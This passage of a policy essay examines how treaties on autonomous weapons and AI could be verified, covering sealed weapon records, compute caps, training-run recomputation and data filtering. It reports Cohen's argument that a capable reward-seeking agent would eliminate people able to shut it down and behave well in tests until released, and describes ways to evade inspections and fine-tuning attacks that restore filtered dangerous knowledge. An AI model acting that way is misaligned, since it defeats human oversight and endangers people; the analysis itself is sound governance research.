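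A registration rule would make wreckage more useful as evidence. Investigators may be unable to establish whether a wrecked drone was autonomous, but they can see whether it had a glass box. If the treaty requires one on every remotely operated weapon, a missing box is a violation whatever the software did. Even cheap drones would then need a reliable clock and tamper-resistant hardware. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons, but this is less obvious for small drones that an army expects to lose within days.

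A government may also refuse to hand over its records. Because the treaty organization already has the hashes, the government can't substitute altered records, but it can claim that an enemy strike destroyed the originals. In a war this will sometimes be true. If every missing record counts as a violation, honest armies whose command posts were hit will be punished, but if the excuse is allowed, cheaters will use it. Keeping copies in several places would make the excuse less believable. Altmann lists whether states would be willing to release their records as an unknown.

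Jamming causes two problems. The first is that if the enemy cuts the link before the operator gives an order, the weapon can't lawfully fire. Gubrud and Altmann accepted that an operator without positive control must refuse to use the system. Heavy jamming could therefore put much of an army's drone fleet out of action, which is probably the strongest military reason to cheat. Some drones avoid the problem by trailing a fiber-optic cable, but most can't.

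If the jamming starts just after the order, the weapon fires lawfully but never receives the console's identifier. In the truck example, the drone's box would hold a launch at 14:02:32.1 and nothing from the console. Inspectors could still compare the time stamps once they had data from both boxes, but they would lack the proof that this drone was in contact with this console.

Defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles need an exception, because humans are too slow to approve each shot. Gubrud and Altmann would allow these systems under human supervision if they protect people and never fire at people on their own. The system would also have to wait for a human decision for as long as it safely could. A reviewer would have to judge whether there had been time to ask a human.

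### Nuclear launch

Sealed records would add little to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, because they provide evidence only after a weapon fires, and a nuclear launch may never happen. Until one did, the log would be empty whether the command system relied on a president or had software ready to launch by itself. If a launch did take place, a record that inspectors could examine months later would be of little use.

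States could instead seal records of exercises. These would show that people gave the orders during the exercise, but a separate automatic mode could stay switched off until a crisis. The boxes could also regularly signal that no order had passed through, which would confirm that they were working but not show who or what would give the first order. It is also hard to imagine either government letting a foreign organization inspect a device on its nuclear missiles, or having a submarine transmit hashes while it is trying to hide.

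Mittelsteadt's method fits nuclear weapons better in principle, because inspectors could check before any launch that no path leads from an AI subsystem to the launch controls. A physical gap between the two would be good evidence until someone bridged it. But inspectors would need access to some of the most secret equipment a state has, and they still wouldn't learn how much the human relies on AI for warning of an attack. A president with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning might, like Holbrook's participants, have little to check it against.

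### The Oxford assessment

In their 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues compared how well states could verify different kinds of AI agreement. They rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. On whether states could verify rules on computation in data centers, they answered "no" today but "yes" after the same five years. Data centers stay in one place and states could install verification equipment in them, whereas weapons move around and an enemy could use almost any detail of their design to work out countermeasures. The risk of revealing such details is a serious problem for Mittelsteadt's inspections, even if they cover only one subsystem.

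They judged Gubrud and Altmann's scheme more favorably on technical grounds because it needs no speculative technology and probably only minor changes to how armies handle data. But they questioned whether a drone on a mission lasting months or years could store all its data. They also noted that if an army keeps the data at a base instead, inspectors may doubt that it matches what the drone actually did.

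Their main concern was that human reviewers who opened the records would learn about an army's operations, crews and equipment, much of it irrelevant to whether an officer made the decision. A longer delay would make this less damaging, but other states would trust the system less. Ideally a program would review the records without showing them to anyone, but programmers would first have to turn the legal rules on the use of force into something a computer can check, which Harack and colleagues expect to be extremely difficult.

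## Caps on the computation behind an AI output

The Oxford researchers expected rules on computation to be easier to verify than rules on weapons. Anthony Aguirre proposed a worldwide rule on computation in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, but the essay gives his own opinions.

Aguirre argued that the most dangerous AI systems combine high autonomy (they act independently), high generality (they can take on many kinds of task) and high intelligence (they match or beat human experts). A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but not general. He wanted governments to prevent systems that are strong in all three, and above all superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

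People disagree about when a system has these properties, so Aguirre wanted a backstop that was as unambiguous as possible. In the essay's policy chapter, *How to not build AGI*, he proposed two hard limits, which governments could later adjust:

- No output of an AI model may have more than 10²⁷ FLOP of computation behind it.
- No AI system may run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Developers would report their totals for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At first they would send good-faith estimates every quarter. Eventually each output would carry a cryptographically attested total, and functions built into chips (covered in a later section) would enforce the caps. The United States would first pause larger training runs, then negotiate with China and other chipmaking countries to create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

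### What goes into the count

"The computation behind an output" could mean almost anything, so Aguirre defined four terms in an appendix, *Compute accounting technical details*:

- The *compute causal graph* of an output contains every digital computation whose result, if it had been different, could have changed the output. This covers running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI model produced some of the input, the graph includes the computation behind that too, and so on backward until it reaches a point where a human made a "significant change to the input".
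- *Training compute* is all the computation in the causal graph of a trained model, including data preparation and fine-tuning.
- *Output compute* is all the computation in the causal graph of one output, including the training compute of every model that contributed to it.
- The *inference compute rate* is the computation that went into the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs. For a model running steadily, it roughly equals the speed of the cluster it runs on.

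The first cap applies to output compute and the second to the inference compute rate.

Suppose one agent researches a market and writes a report, and a second agent turns the report into a business plan. The plan's output compute includes the training of both models and the work of both agents. If an employee substantially rewrites the report before the second agent sees it, the first model's training and the first agent's work no longer count. The total therefore grows as AI systems use one another's outputs and falls when a person substantially rewrites those outputs, so the definition includes a notion of autonomy as well as size.

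The count also errs toward including too much. Regulators would add an earlier computation to a later one's total if it could physically have influenced it, unless there was a clear reason to think it hadn't. A thousand agents working for different customers should each have a separate total, but if they share a network and a memory, their owner would have to show that they didn't affect one another.

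### How long the budget lasts

Take a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It might have a trillion parameters and 150 trillion tokens of training data, since 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹⁴ = 9 × 10²⁶. The cap leaves 10²⁶ FLOP for running it. How long that lasts without a significant human change depends on how fast the system runs:

| What is running | Speed | Time until it reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|
| The fastest system the second cap allows | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days |
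| 10,000 linked chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days |
| One such chip | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,170 years |

The durations in the last two rows are for chips running at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, they would be two and a half times as long.

A single agent may not need a whole chip. This model uses about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so an agent that writes 50 tokens a second uses 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, ignoring the text it reads. A million of these agents could run together before reaching the speed limit, and they would use up the budget in 11.6 days. One agent alone could run for more than 30,000 years. If it wrote only orders to fire, each 20 tokens long, it could send 2.5 trillion of them before exceeding the budget.

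The caps therefore restrain huge collectives of agents but barely restrict a single agent. That suits Aguirre's main purpose, since the runaway he feared would probably involve a great deal of very fast AI work. He conceded that unless a compute limit is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. But if the caps replaced a rule that humans must make military decisions, they would allow nearly everything the rule was meant to forbid.

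The caps would also block harmless uses, because any output from a model whose training alone exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP breaks the rule, even a translated menu. When Aguirre wrote the essay, the cap was higher than the training compute of any existing model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that frontier training compute grows roughly fivefold a year. At that pace, a developer would cross the cap about five months after a run of Grok 4's size. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that one recent model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If so, the cap as written would already forbid all use of that model.

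If governments raised the cap to allow larger models, existing smaller models could also run longer without a human change, because the cap covers both training and running a model. At 10²⁸ FLOP, the model in the table would have 91 times as much computation left, and the fastest legal system could run it for almost three years without a human change.

One problem with the speed limit is that FLOP/s only loosely measures how much work agents can do, because inference also depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. On those figures, a given number of FLOP/s supported about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. A fixed cap on speed would therefore allow larger collectives each year,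 even if everyone complied with it.

### What makes a human change significant

Suppose a company runs the fastest permitted system, and on the eleventh day an employee edits the system's list of goals. If the edit counts as significant, the computation done so far no longer counts toward the cap, and the system can run for another 11.6 days. The company could schedule such an edit every eleven days and never reach the cap.

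A minimum length for edits would not reliably separate significant changes from token ones. Changing "north" to "south" in an order alters one word but reverses the army's direction, while retyping three pages may alter nothing that matters. The regulator would still have to judge how much of the decision the human made, a judgment that Aguirre's number was supposed to make unnecessary.

The wording is also a poor measure of human control in the military case. An officer who studies a target for 20 seconds and approves it makes a decision but doesn't change the input, so on a literal reading the count continues, while one who absentmindedly corrects a grid reference might reset it. Regulators could decide that approval counts as a change, but then even an officer who approves 400 orders an hour, or one every nine seconds, would reset the count each time.

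The count also depends on human judgment when a developer trains several models and keeps only one. The computation spent on the rejected models doesn't count if people make the choice, but it presumably does if software makes it, because the software's result could have changed which model was kept. A person could therefore remove a very large amount of computation from the count by signing off on the software's recommendation.

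Chips can count operations, but they can't detect whether a person or a program typed the new instructions. Aguirre wanted to limit oversight to such chip readings, with no direct access to data or models. This would make the scheme less intrusive, but inspectors couldn't check where the count should restart. They would need something like the sealed console records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for weapons, covering every time a person claimed to have changed something.

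The operations are hard to count when the inspected party is a government. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting what AI models do after training. Fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. This category includes armies that run their own models.

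### Risk tiers and "passive" systems

Aguirre didn't rely on the caps to deal with autonomy. He handled it separately, through safety regulation and legal liability.

The regulation would sort systems into five tiers. A system weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence would face no requirements. One strong in a single property might need a safety case, which is a documented argument that it is safe enough, before deployment. Developers of a system strong in two would have to register it before training, then get a safety case and independent audits approved before deployment. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training, and deployment would require guarantees that include an off switch nobody can remove. A model that exceeded either compute cap would fall in the top tier, where training and deployment are prohibited until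 countries agree to lift the cap.

For autonomy, a system counts as strong if it can carry out complex, multi-step tasks without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to". Trading bots qualify in Aguirre's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 does not, although programmers had wrapped it in agent scaffolds within weeks of its release in 2023. Those agents often got stuck or looped, which may be why he left it out, in which case the classification depends on how well a model performs as an agent and not just on whether someone has built the scaffold.

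The liability scheme works through incentives. Developers normally pay for harm only if they were at fault. For systems that combine all three properties, Aguirre proposed strict liability, under which developers pay whether or not they were careless. Liability would also be joint, so a victim could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to the ordinary rules by qualifying for one of several safe harbors. One covers "passive" systems, which have very little ability, "even under modest modification", to act or perform complex tasks without direct human involvement.

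The modification clause prevents a system from qualifying as passive if an engineer could make it autonomous by changing one setting. An agent that sends every order to an officer for approval would not qualify, because removing the approval step is a trivial change. SALT II applied similar reasoning to tankers, which needed more than a cosmetic difference to avoid counting as bombers. Without the clause, a developer could sell a system with its autonomy switched off, claim the safe harbor, and leave customers to switch it on.

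Whether a model counts as passive depends on how much modification is considered modest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the computation of the original training. For the model in the table, 1% would be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy 10,000 chips for about 26 days at 40% of full speed. That is small next to the original training but far more than most customers could afford. If fine-tuning on that scale is modest, hardly any capable general model is passive, since developers could probably train most of them to act as agents with less computation. If only changes to the scaffold are modest, more models are passive, but a state with a few thousand chips could turn a passive model into an active one.

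The safe harbors also differ in how much a developer has to prove. To show that a system is passive, the developer needs a safety case and the approval of an agency or an accredited auditor. Another safe harbor covers systems at least ten times below the compute caps and requires only credible estimates of training compute and maximum speed. Since a system needs only one safe harbor, a fully autonomous agent trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could avoid strict liability without anyone examining its autonomy. It could still fall in a high regulatory tier under Aguirre's scheme, but the company would no longer have the financial reason to avoid autonomy.

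Liability would do little to restrain armies. It deters companies that expect to lose in court, but governments seldom pay damages to the people their weapons hit.

### The case for and against counting computation

Aguirre called compute a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk". Other supporters of compute thresholds also concede that compute is an indirect measure of risk, and most recommend a less restrictive use for the thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that training compute is the best measure available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. Developers can calculate it cheaply and even estimate it before training starts, and cloud companies can verify it without learning trade secrets. Training compute is also hard to get around, because a developer who cuts computation generally gets a weaker model.

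Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use a compute threshold only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would undergo tests, and the results would determine what restrictions it needed. They would allow precautionary restrictions based on compute alone, as long as regulators could lift any that proved unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against feeding compute thresholds directly into high-stakes decisions. This caution is largely because banning a harmless model would deprive everybody of it, whereas testing it would take only some of the developer's time and money.

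*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for a firmer rule, in which compute thresholds trigger a pause in AI development, because thresholds are objective and let governments step in before dangerous capabilities emerge. A model can be tested only once it exists, and by then someone may have stolen it or started using it. Aguirre similarly worried about building systems first and deciding afterward whether they were too dangerous.

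The best-known critic of fixed compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who considered them shortsighted and likely to fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She objects in part that the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, which a later section discusses, and that developers can improve a model in ways that thresholds don't count.

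Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four of those ways and suggested repairs:

- A developer can fine-tune a model that is just below the threshold. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.
- A developer can use an existing model to train a new one, for example by having the new model imitate the old one's answers (distillation). They suggested assuming a saving of up to ten times.
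- A developer can enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, which saves 20% to 76%.
- A developer can spend more computation on each answer. Spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount typically saves a factor of about 100 in training.

Aguirre's count handles some of these better than existing law does. It includes inference, all fine-tuning and, for a distilled model, the training of the older model. Ansari notes that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the US executive order of 2023, since revoked, addresses inference.

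But adding inference to training in a single total does almost nothing about the fourth loophole. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the developer uses 1,000 times as much computation for each answer, the model may perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is the cap, according to Pistillo and Villalobos's rule of thumb. The longer answer still uses only 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which adds one part in 50 million to the total, so the official count stays at 1% of the cap. A separate limit on computation per answer would address this more directly, though it would also prevent a model from using a lot of computation on a harmless mathematical problem.

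### How well computation predicts what agents can do

If training compute predicted ability closely, a cap on it could still work as a crude limit on what unsupervised agents can do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest recent study of this relationship, covering 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of the variation in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, came from training compute, from general progress over time, and from the company that built the model.

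Ten times as much compute multiplied a model's odds of a right answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all 809 models but between 80% and 90% of performance at the frontier. These figures can both be right because the frontier estimate is based on the best models at the beginning and end of the period. The later one used nearly 5,000 times as much compute, so other influences look small by comparison.

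A cap has the harder task of separating models that are fairly close together. But in the study, even after accounting for the company and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used their compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. An efficient model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 10²⁷, and only the second would be near Aguirre's cap.

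Exam scores also say little about whether a model can work unsupervised. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked at something closer to this, the length of the software tasks that an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. They assumed that this "time horizon" depends on training compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, *A*. If the relationship is a power law, then

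log(time horizon) = α + γ log *A* + γ log *C*

where α and γ are constants. With the same methods, plotting the time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line. They tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit).

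This is evidence that more compute makes better agents, over about four orders of magnitude, but Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it is limited. They inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. More important for a cap, they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, so the 0.906 leaves out any constant difference between families. It shows that a larger Llama model should be a better agent than a smaller one, but a cap that applies to every developer requires comparing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen.

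Comparing models by the computation used to train them can be misleading, even within one company. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training, where new methods for teaching models to reason could achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the computation in the first stage. Epoch AI expected later models to use more computation again once OpenAI learned to apply these methods at a larger scale.

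Under Aguirre's definitions, GPT-5's total could exceed GPT-4.5's if OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to generate training data for GPT-5, because GPT-5's count would then include the training of both models. Epoch AI raises the general question of whether a larger model's computation should count in such cases, but doesn't say that this happened with GPT-5. To calculate GPT-5's total, an inspector would need to know what OpenAI trained it on, which a meter on the chips wouldn't show.

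## Restrictions on how models are trained

The data a developer trains on and the behavior it rewards help show whether a training run will produce a translator or an agent. They are better evidence than the number of operations, which can't distinguish the two. Some researchers therefore want to limit autonomy during training, before the system exists.

### Long-term planning agents

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell made the best-known proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024. They argued that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

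"Regulating advanced artificial agents" defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects A to serve a given goal better over a long period. The main example today is a system trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is the *reward*, and one attempt from start to finish is an *episode*.

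In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that a very advanced system of this kind would be good at getting reward. To secure as much as possible, it would have to remove anything that might stop the reward, including people who could shut it down. Safety tests might not reveal this danger. Cohen expected that developers could fool such systems with simulated chances to escape, perhaps for years, but that eventually one system would recognize the simulation and behave well until it was released.

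The ban would apply before any test because a capable agent might recognize the test, whereas Heim and Koessler would use test results to decide what happens to a large model. The case for a blanket ban would be much weaker if someone found a safety test that a capable agent couldn't recognize, and Cohen said the rules should be relaxed as the science improves.

The ban covers only "sufficiently capable" agents, so it still needs a proxy for capability. Cohen suggested listing the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimating what resources and training would produce them. A compute threshold could exempt everything below it, but Cohen was unsure where to set it and mentioned first "10 to the 20 something" FLOP, then perhaps "10 to the 30 something".

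Cohen would also exempt models that purely imitate people, because their output should be about as effective as what the person would have written, however much computation they do internally. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio and others, argues that even a model that only imitates human goals and thinking could surpass people, because it can run as many copies that exchange information very quickly. Both arguments could be right, since Cohen's is about a single copy and the paper's is about thousands. Human-level ability is already enough for a model to make a decision to open fire.

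Bengio's alternative in the 2025 paper is "Scientist AI", a system designed to explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. Scientist AI could be used to guard other AI systems. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and ordinary software would block it if that probability was too high.

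An engineer could also make the same system part of an agent by building a scaffold that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries out that action. Training a model without goals therefore doesn't stop someone from using it autonomously. It may still remove the danger that Cohen described, because nothing in the model's training rewarded it for staying switched on.

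### What a training rule could name

"Long-term planning agent" describes a system's purpose, and inspectors would need something more concrete to look for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, lists properties of a training run that they could check, such as the kinds of data in it and the share of steps that used reinforcement learning. A rule aimed at agents could name four things, each of which leaves traces:

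| What the rule restricts | Code and settings | Data | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of episodes | The maximum steps or minutes per attempt | Transcripts of attempts | The length of each attempt |
| Tool-use environments | The simulated browser, computer or drone | The tasks set there | Every tool call and its result |
| Reward for finished tasks | The scoring program | Tests and answer keys | Each score and when it arrived |
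| Types of data | The filter and its settings | The training files | Hashes of the files, in the order the model read them |

A limit on episode length is easy to read in a settings file, but a developer can easily undermine it. Suppose the limit is ten steps. A developer could stop every attempt after ten steps and have a second model score how promising the situation looks. That score can reflect a goal hundreds of steps away, so the model being trained would still learn to pursue that goal.

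Cohen's design for an agent with a truly short horizon requires more than a configured value. The agent works with a person in a sealed room, and the episode ends before the door opens. Nothing that happens outside can affect its reward, so it has no reason to influence the outside world.

Tool-use environments are easier to notice, because developers have to build or buy them. But a model can also learn tool use from ordinary text, which includes many command-line sessions and bug reports. Banning the environments would make agents worse without entirely preventing them from learning to use tools.

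Whether inspectors can tell that a model is rewarded for finishing tasks depends on who or what does the scoring. If a program runs a set of tests and awards one point when they all pass, inspectors can see this by reading the program. If another neural network awards the points, reading its code won't show which behavior it scores highly. Inspectors would have to test the scoring network on many examples, and could still miss important cases.

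Rules on the types of data used in training are hard to check because, although individual files are readable, nobody can read 150 trillion tokens. Inspectors would need software to search the data, and it would miss some forbidden material and flag some harmless material.

### Checking a declared run

All these traces are on the developer's computers, so a developer could hand over a clean set of files that had nothing to do with the real model. Shavit's scheme is meant to prevent this. It asks the developer to keep a *training transcript*, which consists of the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and *checkpoints* (copies of the model's parameters saved at intervals). The check has four steps:

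1. Before training, the developer commits to the data and settings by recording a hash of them.
2. During training, software built into the chips hashes the parameters in their memory at random moments.
3. Inspectors later choose chips at random and read the hashes. The developer has to supply a transcript that accounts for each one.
4. Inspectors start from some of the checkpoints, repeat the training up to the next checkpoint, and compare the results.

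The last step is *recomputation*, rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. It would run on a small computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so inspectors would never see the raw data. For training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

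The early commitment matters because a developer who already has a forbidden model could otherwise make up an innocent training history that ends with the same parameters. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method that makes this harder, in which a hash of the whole dataset determines both the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document would change both, and the checkpoints would no longer fit the declared order.

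Choi and colleagues also found a way to test that fit. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. Inspectors can therefore check whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data supposedly used just before it. Run on 1% of the data, these tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

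The researchers then tried to fool their own tests by secretly adding either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code to one segment of a small model's training. The memorization test missed both additions, because inspectors can't test for documents they don't know about. Recomputing the segment from only the declared data exposed both, because it produced different parameters. A developer who hid a modest amount of data in only a few segments could still escape detection, unless the inspectors happened to recompute one of those segments.

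Differences between chips also complicate recomputation. In an example from *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), the same short calculation produces 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.0020 on another because the chips round and add differently. If inspectors allow for such mismatches, a cheat may be able to hide small changes. Badash and colleagues worked out the rounding rules of three generations of NVIDIA chips and reproduced 100,000 random matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. They have not yet extended this to a full training run, which includes other operations and spreads the work over many chips.

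A more complete system already exists for fine-tuning. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps, and records hashes at the block boundaries. A customer can later choose blocks to be recomputed inside protected hardware. The recording slowed the fine-tuning of two language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by 11% to 36%. Developers may find that hard to accept. Shavit thought an overhead of 1% would be far easier to accept than 20%. The system also depends on the customer having supplied the training data, whereas under a treaty the inspected party would choose it.

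Reinforcement learning is the kind of training that a rule on agents would most need to cover, and it is the hardest to check. A developer can't commit to the data in advance because the model generates it during training, and each attempt depends on its parameters at that moment. Shavit saw no obvious way around this in 2023, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

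A developer could instead commit to the environment, the scoring program and the random numbers, and log every attempt. Inspectors could then repeat a sample of the attempts from a saved checkpoint. This might catch a falsified attempt in the sample, but it wouldn't prove that no other history could lead to the same model. It also wouldn't work if the agent had trained on the live internet or with people, since nobody can rerun those interactions.

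### How many segments to check

Suppose inspectors divide a declared run into segments, each between two checkpoints, and a fraction *f* of them contain forbidden training. One segment chosen at random is clean with probability 1 − *f*. If there are many segments, each draw barely affects the next, so the chance that *k* randomly chosen segments are all clean is (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

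P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 1% of segments break the rule and inspectors check 300, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049.

| Share of segments that break the rule | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so sampling is attractive for very long runs. If a run has 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3% of the work. For the trillion-parameter model in the previous section, trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that would take 10,000 chips about eight days.

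Storage is a problem, though. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of that model takes up 2 terabytes, so 100,000 of them would take up 200 petabytes, not counting the extra data needed to resume training. Saving only 1,000 checkpoints would reduce this to 2 petabytes, but each segment would be a hundred times longer, and checking 300 segments would mean repeating 30% of the run.

The formula assumes that the developer commits to the whole record before learning which segments the inspectors will choose, and that recomputing a bad segment always exposes it. If recomputing exposes a bad segment only half the time, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

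A cheat would also try to minimize *f* by concentrating the forbidden training in a few segments. Jin and colleagues calculated how well their system would detect a change to 10% of a model's parameters at a single step. In one configuration, the change touched only one block, so a customer who checked half the blocks had a 50% chance of finding it. If inspectors can guess where violations are likely, such as in the final stages of training, they can check those segments more heavily.

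Above all, the formula assumes that the developer declared the run. A developer could declare a clean run, copy the finished model, and give the copy agent training on other chips. Every declared segment would be clean, so *f* would be zero and no number of checks would find the agent training. Shavit's snapshots reduce this risk only on chips that the inspectors know about, and Shavit acknowledged that the scheme doesn't cover small training runs or the fine-tuning of existing models.

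*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a partial remedy. A data center keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation. Scher and Thiergart warn that rerunning the recorded computations to check them would need a data center that rival governments both trust, which they call "a tall order", and that most verification methods still need years of development.

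Such accounting works better against large hidden runs than small ones. Fine-tuning the trillion-parameter model on 300 million tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 52 chips could do in a day at 40% of full speed. In a data center with 10,000 chips, that is about half a percent of one day's capacity, which an operator could easily pass off as maintenance or failed jobs. A training rule is therefore durable only if what it keeps out of the model can't be added by a short fine-tuning run, which inspectors would be unlikely to notice.

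### How long missing knowledge stays missing

The best evidence on such gaps comes from *data filtering*, in which a developer removes selected material before training. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some without documents relevant to biological weapons. Their strongest filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the main training documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on other subjects.

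O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance. Other researchers had consistently undone earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, within a few hundred steps.

But the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run it could also run a longer one. They suspect that good data would be harder to get than computing power. The biology benchmark and its companion datasets, for instance, cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost might stop an amateur but not a government, and an army would already have manuals for its own weapons to use as data.

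The filtered models could also use dangerous information they were given, and did well on the same kind of question when shown a passage that contained the answer. A scaffold with a search tool can supply such passages automatically. Adding *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of forbidden topics, made the models worse at using the passages. But none of the defenses held when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the passages.

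Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtered-out knowledge harder to restore. They removed medical text from the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be fine-tuned on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At about a billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and one trained with both filtering and the suppression steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage was only threefold for their smallest model, so it may keep growing with model size.

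In absolute terms, though, 2.09 million tokens is tiny. Training a model of that size on them takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or half a minute on one chip at 40% of full speed. The figure also looks inconsistent with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The most likely explanation is that the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their vocabulary and style, which is much easier than learning enough to answer expert questions. Even after Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models had caught up at predicting papers, they were still worse at medical questions than models that had only gone through filtering.

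Inspectors who confirm that a developer filtered its data still can't be sure how well the model will resist fine-tuning, because two models with the same knowledge and the same answers can differ in how easily they learn more. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a test on two of O'Brien and colleagues' models, one filtered and one unfiltered. The researchers rescaled some of the filtered model's parameters in a way that leaves its answers unchanged, then fine-tuned it on 1,172 examples. The rescaled model was 8.7 percentage points more accurate on dangerous biology than the original after the same fine-tuning. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn 17.3 points less. The fine-tuning used a very simple method, and the effect might be smaller with the methods developers normally use.

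### Why general skill is harder to leave out

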